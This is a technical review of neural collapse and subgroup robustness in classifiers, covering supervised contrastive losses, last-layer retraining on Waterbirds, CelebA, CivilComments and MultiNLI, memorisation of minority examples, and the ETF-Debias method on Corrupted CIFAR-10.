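*The Details Matter* proposes a remedy that adds a second term to a slightly modified version of this loss. Let h_i′ be the feature of an altered copy of image i, such as a cropped or recoloured one. The extra term is

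−log( exp(⟨h_i, h_i′⟩/τ) / Σ_{p in P(i)} exp(⟨h_i, h_p⟩/τ) ).

The first term keeps the classes apart. The second is small when an image lies close to its own copy and far from the rest of its class, so it spreads out the images inside each class.

The researchers tested the loss by training a network on broad labels, freezing it and fitting a linear classifier to finer labels. The main reported gain is 4.4 points of accuracy, but individual gains over the plain supervised contrastive loss range from 0.2 points on MNIST to 23.6 on CIFAR-10, so 4.4 is a poor summary. The researchers also clustered the features to guess the hidden groups, then trained a second model to do well on the worst of them. They report that this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 2.5 points.

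The follow-up by Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Perfectly Balanced*, gives fuller results. The table adds the ceiling that complete test collapse would impose, assuming that the finer classes are equally common:

| Dataset | Training labels → finer labels | Ceiling under collapse | Supervised contrastive | With spreading term | Label-free contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2 → 10 | 20% | 95.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
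| CIFAR-10 | 2 → 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 → 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 → 200 | 33.5% | 43.9% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

Even with the plain loss, results stayed above the ceiling on all four datasets, so the test features had not fully collapsed. The spreading term helped most on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues suggest that having only two broad labels makes collapse easier. MNIST also had two labels but lost much less, so the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. Training without labels did slightly better than the modified loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For finer tasks, the spreading term therefore mostly recovers what training on broad labels had removed.

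Separating the subclasses within a class depends on how its features are arranged as well as how spread out they are. A network flexible enough to put any image anywhere could shuffle the features within a class without changing the loss, leaving the class just as spread out but its subclasses thoroughly mixed. Chen and colleagues argue that altered copies of the images help prevent this because similar images tend to have similar copies. Removing this augmentation reduced accuracy on the finer labels by 35.4 points.

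They also added features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, which makes it keep details that the label doesn't capture. With both additions, accuracy on finer labels averaged 11.1 points higher across five datasets than with plain supervised contrastive learning. Worst-group accuracy on celebrity portraits rose from 66.1% to 89.4%. The gain was only 1.8 points on bird photographs, and performance on skin images fell slightly, so the improvement in robustness depends heavily on the dataset.

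Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out a risk in the spreading term. On its own, it has an optimum in which images of the same class are further apart than images of different classes. They recommend mixing in the ordinary label-free loss, which moves each image away from all other images instead of only those in its class. If that loss has weight α and classes are large, the optimum avoids collapse when

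α > C / (C − 1 + exp(C/((C−1)τ))).

For ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At the common setting of 0.1 it is almost zero, although α must always exceed 1/n, where n is the number of images per class. In practice, the number of images per class in a batch replaces n. The within-class variance measured on CIFAR-10 closely matched the prediction.

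### Why subclasses merge on new images

The optimum of the contrastive loss describes training images, so it cannot explain on its own why subclasses also merge on new images. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this with a linear model in which each input is the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, an irrelevant feature and noise. The model has far more dimensions than training examples. They proved that all optimal solutions merge the subclasses on the training set, but that some still separate them almost perfectly on new data.

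A small example shows how this can happen. Take two training inputs from the same class,

x_1 = v_1 + v_2 + ξ_1 and x_2 = v_1 − v_2 + ξ_2,

where v_1 is the class direction, v_2 is the subclass direction and all four vectors are perpendicular with length 1. Consider the weight vector

w = v_2 − ξ_1 + ξ_2.

It gives 1 − 1 = 0 for the first input and −1 + 1 = 0 for the second, so the subclasses get the same output in training. New inputs have different noise, which has little effect on the output of w, so w gives about +1 for one subclass and −1 for the other. The network has used the noise in its training examples to cancel a difference between the subclasses that it can still detect in new inputs.

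Hiding the difference in this way requires larger weights than ignoring the subclass feature v_2. Xue and colleagues proved that the optimal solution with the smallest weights ignores v_2. They suspect that merging on test data happens because gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, but they did not prove that gradient descent reaches the smallest-weight solution.

They also trained a ResNet18 with the supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs, then fell as the network lost the subclass features it had learned. Accuracy on the superclasses did not drop.

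In their comparison of losses, the supervised loss gave 26.1% accuracy on the original classes, not far above the 20% ceiling. Giving the label-free loss a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy to 41.4%. Chen and colleagues got 56.1% from the supervised loss with the same broad and fine labels, but they used a vision transformer and trained it jointly with cross-entropy. The loss alone therefore does not determine how much subclass information is kept.

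### How much collapse is best for transfer

Recent results mostly favour moderate collapse, but the benefit can be small. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of α and tested it on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was highest, at 69.1%, when within-class variance was 0.133. It was about one point lower (68.0%) near collapse, at a variance of 0.014, and six points lower (63.1%) when the model was trained without labels, at a variance of 0.830.

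The choice of layer may explain why the loss was so small. The researchers measured variance after a projector, a small network attached for the contrastive loss, but removed the projector and tested the features from the layer before it. Those features may have been less collapsed.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared features from the main network with features from the projector. They designed the projector to collapse, which helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs, and added a penalty that keeps features apart in the main network. In a VGG17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, features from the main network gave an average error of 41.9% on eight other datasets, and those from the more collapsed projector gave 66.4%. A ResNet18 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern.

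Reducing collapse does not always improve transfer. In the transformer, the method more than doubled the NC1 value of the features compared with ordinary training, but transfer error only fell from 52.7% to 52.6%. Later layers also specialise in the training task in ways other than collapse. In the VGG17, changing the type of normalisation alone accounted for ten points, and that change could have helped for reasons unrelated to collapse.

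Total variance may also be the wrong thing to measure, because scatter perpendicular to the line between two class means does not affect which mean is nearer. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) count only the variance along that line and divide it by the squared distance between the means. With many labelled examples and similar variance in both classes, a nearest-mean classifier's error on the two classes is at most four times this ratio.

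As several networks trained without labels for 1,000 epochs on a small version of ImageNet, the directional measure fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.12, while the ordinary measure, which counts scatter in all directions, fell only modestly. Features can therefore support accurate classification from a few examples without each class collapsing to a point. This weakens the case that new classes must collapse fully for transfer to work, and examples within a class may still differ in other ways.

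One set of features can support several labellings at once. Suppose colour and shape vary independently. Images of any one colour then include every shape, so a difference between shapes along the colour direction would add to the variance within each colour. If that variance is small, the directions for colour and shape must be nearly perpendicular. Luthra and colleagues proved this and observed it in artificial images that varied in colour, background style, shape and size. Their proof assumes that the labellings are independent and balanced, so it does not apply to correlated labels, such as animal and background when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

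## Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues tried to raise accuracy on the weakest subgroups of a class without knowing which examples belonged to them. They trained a network normally and clustered its features within each class. They then trained a second network to minimise the highest average loss of any cluster, instead of the average loss over all examples.

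Two of their test datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, appear throughout this literature. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, about 95% of them on a matching background. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities labelled blond or not blond, and about 6% of the blond people are men. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy but 63.3% in the worst group. Training on the clusters raised worst-group accuracy to 76.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, whereas second-stage training with the true groups reached 89.3%.

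Clustering put most of the rare examples together but mixed them with common ones. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster held at least 91% of the water birds on land, and those birds made up at least 19% of the cluster. A cluster that just met both minimums would contain about 270 of the 1,113 water birds, only 51 of them on land. The blond men in CelebA were even harder to isolate, with a minimum share of 14%. Features from a large pretrained network raised that share to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. The portraits of blond men and women were therefore easy to separate, but the features of the network trained on hair colour partly mixed them. On the other datasets, pretrained features did worse than the network's own.

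The clusters were cleaner when the differences between subgroups were more visible. On photographs of skin lesions, the clusters almost perfectly separated benign images with a coloured patch from those without one.

These clusters are only weak evidence about networks close to collapse. For both Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues chose a strongly regularised network over an ordinary one because its clusters were more distinct. The weight decay of 1.0 on Waterbirds, 10,000 times the ordinary value, probably kept the network from fitting the training data fully.

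Their argument about accuracy gaps applies more widely. A classifier's prediction depends only on the feature, so if two groups in a class had the same distribution of features, it would be equally accurate on both. Suppose it classifies 95% of one group correctly and 60% of the other. If we guessed that every correctly classified example came from the first group and every misclassified one from the second, we would be right for 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. That averages 67.5%, compared with 50% by chance. A large accuracy gap on test images therefore means that the groups have not merged there, although they may have merged on the training images.

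### The groups in each dataset

CivilComments and MultiNLI are the corresponding benchmarks for text. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The label records whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither, and the attribute is a negation word in the second sentence. The training sets divide as follows:

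| Dataset | Class | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share of the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | land bird | on land: 3,498 | on water: 184 | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | water bird | on water: 1,057 | on land: 56 | 5.0% |
| CelebA | not blond | women: 71,629 | men: 66,874 | 48.3% |
| CelebA | blond | women: 22,880 | men: 1,387 | 5.7% |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 | 37.9% |
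| CivilComments | toxic | identity: 17,784 | no identity: 12,731 | 41.7% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 | 16.3% |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 | 2.2% |
| MultiNLI | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 | 2.9% |

Only 5% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds are pictured on land, so the mean of the waterbird class lies almost at the mean of the waterbirds on water. In CivilComments, both groups in each class strongly influence the class mean.

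A shortcut does not always harm the smaller group of a class. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, so a network that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would do badly on entailments with a negation. It would do well on contradictions with a negation, even though they are the smaller group of their class.

### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining takes much less computation than clustering and then training a second network. It keeps a trained network's features fixed and replaces the last layer with one fitted to data held out from the first stage. In its best-known form, deep feature reweighting, the held-out data contain the same number of examples from each group. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list worst-group accuracies of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA for this method.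 An ordinary network's features must therefore contain enough information to classify most of the rare examples correctly.

A small example shows how a new last layer can make such a difference. Let the label y and the attribute a each be +1 or −1, and let them agree in 95% of examples. The features are

core = y + noise with standard deviation 0.6

spurious = a + noise with standard deviation 0.1.

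The least-squares classifier weights each feature by its average difference between the classes, divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature this gives 1/0.36 = 2.78. The spurious feature's average difference is 0.9 times as large, and its within-class variance is 0.01 from noise plus 0.19 from the examples where a and y disagree, so its weight is 0.9/0.20 = 4.5. In the rare groups the two features point in opposite directions and the spurious one usually determines the prediction, so accuracy there is 16%, compared with 95.8% on average. When the classifier is retrained on balanced groups, the spurious feature no longer helps to predict the label, so its weight falls to zero and accuracy is 95.2% in every group.

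*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for features with Gaussian noise, in which worst-group error depends on how closely the classifier aligns with the spurious and core directions.

### The collapse hypothesis

In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, and their first hypothesis relied on neural collapse.

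According to the hypothesis, training features collapse to class means dominated by the larger groups, which biases the original last layer. Features of held-out images do not collapse, so a new last layer trained on them can use differences that were missing from the features used to train the original. Gradient descent on logistic regression also tends towards the classifier with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Under some conditions, that classifier has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

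Full collapse would make held-out data necessary. If every training example of a class has the same feature, the last layer's loss depends only on the total weight of each class. Shifting weight from water birds on water to water birds on land would therefore leave the loss unchanged.

Hill and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and a pretrained BERT, a language model, on the two text datasets. They tracked the NC1 statistic for more than three times the usual number of training steps. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, and the training and held-out values remained within a factor of ten of each other. A Swin transformer, another image network, gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

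The results did not support the part about margins either. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out data and its test accuracy was never above 0.53, and on CivilComments it was close to zero. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had not converged to the widest-margin classifier.

### Which features the statistic measured

The evidence against collapse is weaker than it appears, because Hill and colleagues seem to have measured a different vector from the one the classifier receives. They list a feature size of 100,352 for ResNet-50, but the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 takes 2,048 numbers as input. The network computes 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid over the image, then averages them across the 49 cells (pooling). The listed size is 7 × 7 × 2,048, the size of the grid before pooling.

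The other sizes fit the same explanation. The Swin transformer's 37,632 numbers are 7 × 7 × 768. BERT's sizes of 98,304 and 168,960 are 128 × 768 and 220 × 768, or one vector for each position in the text, whereas its standard classifier uses a single vector of 768. A misprint is unlikely, because the paper introduces a method to avoid storing two matrices that would take 150 GiB for ResNet-50, which is the correct figure for 100,352 dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, each matrix would take 32 MiB. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also defines features as the "vectorized" output of the penultimate layer.

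Pooling can turn scattered features into collapsed ones. In a grid with two cells and one number per cell, for example, land birds might always give (0, 0), while water birds give (10, 0) in three quarters of images and (0, 10) in the rest, depending on where the bird is. Pooling by averaging the cells gives every land bird the feature 0 and every water bird the feature 5, so both classes collapse completely and the NC1 statistic is 0. Before pooling, the class means differ by (7.5, 2.5), and moving a water bird changes its feature partly along that direction, so NC1 is 0.12.

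Pooling can also raise the statistic. If one cell contains noise but no average difference between the classes, that noise does not affect the statistic before pooling. Averaging then mixes it into the feature that separates the classes. We therefore cannot determine from the published curves whether the classifier's actual input collapsed, or even whether they overstate or understate the statistic for that input.

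The estimates are also noisy. To save memory, Hill and colleagues estimated the trace of M = Σ_W Σ_B† by averaging zᵀMz over K random vectors z. They argue that the relative error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, but this requires M to have many eigenvalues of similar size. With two classes, Σ_B has rank one, so M has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Their own variance formula,

(tr(MMᵀ) + tr(M²)) / (K (tr M)²),

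then gives at least 2/K however many dimensions there are. They used ten random vectors for the images and three for the text. The standard deviation of a single estimate was therefore at least 45% of the true value on Waterbirds and CelebA, and at least 82% on CivilComments. Random estimation was not even necessary, because for two classes whose means differ by d, the statistic is exactly

2 dᵀΣ_W d / ‖d‖⁴,

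which requires only the class means and the position of each example along d. Noise of this size could not hide a steady fall of several orders of magnitude, but it does make the comparison between training and held-out data less precise.

The training recipe is a separate reason to expect little collapse. Hill and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.0001, so the decay shrank the weights by at most one part in a billion per step, or 0.0015% over the 100 epochs (about 15,000 steps) on Waterbirds. In the optimiser comparison by Zhao and colleagues, runs of practical length collapsed only with weight decay, and this recipe has almost none. Its random crops and flips may also hinder collapse. On MultiNLI, the network may not have reached the terminal phase. LaBonte and colleagues used a similar recipe, and none of their BERT models, which had 4 to 109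 million weights, fitted all the training labels.

### Retraining with the same group balance

A second experiment tests the hypothesis without measuring collapse. If held-out data help because their features have not collapsed, retraining should help even when the groups are no better balanced than in the first stage.

Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages, setting it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and balanced the classes by removing examples. For a fair comparison, they trained the networks without a retraining stage on the first-stage and held-out data together. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy substantially only if the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data. If the ratio was lower, retraining reduced it.

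They also correlated worst-group accuracy with and without retraining across the ratios. The average correlations were about 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.75 on CelebA, 0.997 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. These figures are less precise than they look because they compare curves over only five ratios, and one of the CelebA correlations was 0.35. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so it would be perfect even if retraining always lowered accuracy by ten points. The direct comparison at equal ratios is better evidence that balance explains the gains.

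The result also held on the original datasets. Without any balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, ordinary training did better than every version of retraining. Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1.

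Several methods that seem to work without group labels improve the balance indirectly. Equalising the classes in CelebA raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data. In earlier Waterbirds experiments, the retraining data came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. A third method, automatic feature reweighting, gives a held-out example a weight proportional to

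exp(−γp) / n_y,

where p is the original network's probability for the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with p = 0.95 in the same class. Most of the badly classified examples come from rare groups, so these groups gain weight.

The balance experiment is strong evidence that collapse doesn't explain why retraining works, regardless of the problems with the NC1 measurement. But it doesn't establish whether the pooled training features had collapsed.

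Part of the reason that imbalanced held-out data reproduce the bias may be that linear classifiers favour directions with high variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the widest-margin problem in coordinates rescaled to have equal variance. Among all classifiers that separate the training data with the required margin, the solution has the smallest value of

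Σ_k v_k² / λ_k,

where v_k is the weight on the rescaled direction k and λ_k is the original variance along it. Using a direction with variance 25 therefore costs one twenty-fifth as much as using one with variance 1. If the background causes a large offset between groups, it is a cheap feature for the new last layer to use.

To remedy this, Holstege and colleagues rescale all the directions to equal variance, a step called whitening, before fitting the classifier. Whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks, including when they added it to deep feature reweighting. It needs no group labels, but it can inflate directions that contain mostly noise, so they estimate the variances with a method that corrects for limited data.

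### Wider scatter in the smaller groups

The NC1 statistic pools the groups within a class, but LaBonte and colleagues examined them separately. They fine-tuned a ConvNeXt network on the image datasets and a small BERT on the text datasets, using the best class-balancing method for each. They then computed the largest eigenvalue of each group's feature covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction where the group spreads out most.

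Within a class, this eigenvalue was almost always larger for the smaller group. The only exception was one of three runs for the non-blond class in CelebA, where the two groups are nearly the same size. But a common group in one class could spread out more than a rare group in another.

The class with the largest ratio between these eigenvalues also had the largest accuracy gap between groups in all three runs on each of CelebA and CivilComments, two of three on Waterbirds, and one of three on MultiNLI. This suggests a link, but three of the datasets have only two classes, so many matches would occur by chance.

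Group size alone could account for some of the difference. The largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from few examples tends to be too high. For pure noise with variance 1 in each of p directions and n examples, it is about (1 + √(p/n))². With 1,000 directions, that gives 27 for the 56 water birds on land and 3.9 for the 1,057 on water, although the true variance is 1 in both cases. Real features vary mostly in a few directions, which reduces the bias, and it should matter less in CivilComments because the groups are large. Comparing equal-sized random samples from the two groups would remove most of the bias.

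If the difference is real, it is consistent with rare groups moving more slowly towards the class mean. However, it is a difference in scatter within each group (Σ_in), not in the distance between groups (Σ_sub), so it cannot show whether the groups are merging.

### Memorised minority examples

A network can also fit its rare training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network often learns a rule that works for most examples and memorises the exceptions. Once the training loss reaches zero, training no longer pushes it towards a better rule.

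In an artificial problem from *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, the network first relied on a spurious feature that worked for the majority. When the inputs had no details unique to each example, it later switched to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. When the inputs included such details, the network used them to fit the minority examples and kept relying on the spurious feature.

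This resembles the cancellation that Xue and colleagues describe. The network may map a memorised picture of a cow on sand to the class mean because of details that no other picture shares, so it could map a new picture of a cow on sand somewhere else and misclassify it.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The researchers ranked the network's channels (the filters in its convolutional layers) by the size of their weights or gradients, then zeroed as many as three of the highest-ranked ones. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points in the two common groups, but by up to 11.96 points in the rare ones. Test accuracy in the rare groups changed much less. They concluded that a few channels memorise minority examples.

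The accuracies before removing any channels complicate this conclusion:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The network misclassified more than half of the land birds on water even in training, so it cannot have memorised most of them. It was also far from the terminal phase. The larger changes in the rare groups may partly reflect how many of their images lay near the decision boundary, where any small damage to the network can flip a prediction. The stable test accuracy is better evidence for memorisation, because closeness to the boundary alone should affect test images too. Still, the groups are small, and a change of 11.96 points is only 22 of the 184 land birds on water.

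You et al. then fine-tuned the network to give similar features with and without the critical channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. They note that this procedure also emphasises difficult examples more, so the gain may not come from removing memorisation.

### Separating easy and hard examples

Garg and colleagues use a network's mistakes to build group structure into the classifier. After a first round of training, they split each class into an easy branch for the examples the network classified correctly and a hard branch for the rest. They then train the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can repeat the split on the new branches. At test time, the predicted branch gives both a class and an indication of the group. The method needs no group labels, and its hard branches contained 82% of the land birds on water in Waterbirds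 and 73% of the blond men in CelebA.

How pure the hard branch is depends on how consistently the first network follows the spurious attribute. Let the attribute agree with the label in a share ρ of two-class examples, and let the network's prediction differ from the attribute in a share ε. Then the proportion of minority examples among the mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the misclassified examples, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces their share to 32%, because mistakes on the much larger majority become more common.

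The approach also requires the network to make mistakes on its training data. It makes almost none in the terminal phase, so the hard branches would be nearly empty. Other methods look for groups before training ends for a similar reason. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), for instance, separates groups using the network's outputs from the first few epochs. Automatic feature reweighting avoids the problem by using held-out examples, on which the network still makes mistakes.

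Splitting the labels also changes what the training loss penalizes. Once two groups have different labels, merging them would cause training errors, so the loss directly pushes the network to keep them separate. A rare group becomes a rare class, which can still suffer from having few examples.

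## Corrupted CIFAR-10 and misleading cues

Training stopped well short of the terminal phase for many of the networks trained on Waterbirds and the other group benchmarks. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained for 500 epochs on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has a much stronger shortcut. Each class is paired with one kind of image damage, such as blur, frost or added noise. In their main run, 95% of the training images had the damage paired with their class (aligned images) and 5% had another kind (conflicting images). With 5,000 images per class, about 250 would be conflicting, divided among the other kinds of damage.

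### Before and after epoch 60

Wang and colleagues divide training into two stages at epoch 60. Before then, accuracy on aligned images rose quickly and the measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 fell fast. They conclude that the network was organising its features by the type of damage. Once the error on aligned images was near zero, most of the remaining loss came from the conflicting images. The network went on to fit these too, but its accuracy on conflicting test images stayed low and the collapse measures stopped improving. In a comparison run on ordinary CIFAR-10, all three measures approached zero.

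They report the same pattern on Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own colour, and on photographs in which most dogs are bright and most cats are dark. For the cats and dogs, they put the division at epoch 90.

The aligned images alone cannot show that the network used the damage, because the damage and the object both predict the label. The evidence for a shortcut is the low accuracy on conflicting test images. A more direct test would check whether the features of a frog image with the damage typical of ships lie near the mean of the ship class.

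The comparison run also lacks both the image damage and the misleading correlation, so it cannot separate their effects. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) ran a better control for accuracy. Their network reached 80.0% when the type of damage was independent of the object in training, but 22.7% when the two matched in 99% of the images. The correlation therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Nam and colleagues did not measure collapse, so their results leave open whether damage alone also raises the collapse measures.

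### Training images or test images

Wang and colleagues label their accuracy curves as test results but do not say, in the paper or their conference slides, which images they used for the collapse measures. Training images seem more likely because the formulas use the paper's notation for training samples. The measures also approached zero on ordinary CIFAR-10, whereas Hui and colleagues found that scatter on test images stayed far above zero in similar networks.

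Whether the curves describe training or test images matters most for NC1. If they describe training images, the network fitted the conflicting images without moving them to their class mean, so a subgroup prevented collapse even though the loss was near zero. If they describe test images, poor accuracy alone could explain the stall, because misclassified images usually lie nearer to a wrong class mean, and the training images might still have collapsed completely.

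The conclusion that the network failed to generalise to conflicting images holds either way, because it is based on test accuracy. The choice does not affect NC2 either, because Wang and colleagues compute it from the last layer's weights alone. NC2 therefore cannot be used to distinguish aligned from conflicting images.

It also matters whether NC1 covers the whole class. Suppose ten classes have all their aligned images exactly at the corners of a simplex. The other 5% of each class move towards the corners that match their damage, in equal numbers for each wrong corner:

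| Position of conflicting images | NC1 statistic, all images | NC1 statistic, conflicting images only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At their own class's corner | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to the corner that matches their damage | 0.026 | 1.1 |
| At the corner that matches their damage | 0.11 | 72 |

Conflicting images that are just past halfway to their own corner get the correct label. The statistic for the whole class is then about 0.026, within the range of the most collapsed runs in the optimiser comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Calculating it separately for the conflicting images makes the problem obvious. However, a separate value of zero would not prove that these images have joined their class, because they could have gathered at a different point.

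### Why the network learns the cue first

For an image of class k, the cross-entropy gradient pulls the weight vector w_k towards the image's feature with strength 1 − p_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. At the start of training, every p_k is about 0.1, so the aligned images supply about 95% of the pull. The supplement to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* uses this to explain why the weight vectors first move towards the aligned images.

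The balance later reverses. If p_k reaches 0.999 for aligned images and is still 0.05 for conflicting ones, the conflicting images supply about 50 times as much pull in total. The relative numbers of aligned and conflicting images therefore help explain why the network learns the shortcut first, but they don't explain why it keeps using it.

They also don't explain why the network relies on damage instead of objects, since the aligned images contain both. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles, training a network to recognise the damage with the object as the misleading cue. Accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 99.6% without the correlation. The cue did serious harm only when it was easier to learn than the label.

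The training loss followed the same order. The loss on aligned images quickly fell towards zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose before it began to fall. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 on every image. If it then relies on the corruption so heavily that it gives the true class of a conflicting image a probability of 0.01, the loss on that image rises to 4.6.

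The two stages are not always separate. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial tasks in which both the cue and the true rule had easy and difficult parts, and networks learned the cue and the rule at the same time. Networks learned the rule later when the cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network still eventually learned the rule perfectly when the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time.

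Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to both the small number of conflicting images and the stability of the features formed early. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of images matters more. A few hundred conflicting images per class are few enough for a network to memorise, as in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*.

### Fixed simplex vectors for the cue

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, ETF-Debias, gives the last layer the cue directly, so that the rest of the network has less reason to learn it:

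1. Before training, they construct a randomly oriented simplex with one vector m_b for each value b of the cue. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of damage has its own vector. These vectors have the same dimension as the features and never change.
2. For each training image, the network computes a feature z and joins it to the vector for that image's cue, giving [z, m_b].
3. The last layer computes the class scores from this longer vector, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss.
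4. An additional loss, with a weight of 0.8, trains the network to predict the cue from the difference between its scores with m_b and its scores with zeros in place of m_b.
5. At test time, zeros replace m_b for every image, so the prediction depends only on z.

With a linear last layer, the score of class k (leaving out the constant) is

⟨w_k, z⟩ + ⟨a_k, m_b⟩,

where a_k contains the weights that act on the cue vector. Before z contains anything useful, the best last layer gives a probability of 0.95 to the class that matches the cue and divides the rest evenly. The aligned images then supply a total pull of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048, and the conflicting images supply 0.05 × 0.994 = 0.050. The two groups now influence the features about equally, whereas the ratio was 19 to 1 at the start of ordinary training.

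The supplement derives a similar reweighting by treating exp(u) + exp(v) as an upper bound on exp(u + v), but this bound does not hold in general. For u = v = 2, the sum is 14.8 and exp(u + v) is 54.6. The direct calculation does not need this step. It also suggests that the conflicting images could get far more than an equal share of the pull, because the additional loss keeps increasing the influence of the cue vector.

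The cue vectors also change what the unconstrained features model predicts for subgroups. An aligned image already gets a higher score for its class from m_b, while a conflicting image needs a larger contribution from z to overcome the wrong cue. The best z therefore depends on the cue as well as the label, and exact collapse of z is no longer optimal. But Wang and colleagues report that the collapse measures converged better with ETF-Debias than with ordinary training on all three datasets where they plotted them. The conflict may be small in practice, because a fixed difference between groups matters relatively little if the scores from z grow large enough.

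### Results against other methods

Wang and colleagues compared ETF-Debias with six other methods on two synthetic and three real datasets. Biased FFHQ contains portraits labelled young or old, with gender as the cue. BAR contains six actions, such as climbing and diving, with the location as the cue. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest and largest shares of conflicting training images:

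| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary training | Best of the six other methods | ETF-Debias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 32.2% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 74.2% | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 17.1% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.5% | 62.4% | 65.3% |
| Biased FFHQ | 0.5% | 53.3% | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Biased FFHQ | 5% | 78.9% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
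| Dogs & Cats | 1% | 52.0% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 5% | 76.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| BAR | 1% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| BAR | 5% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 83.7% |

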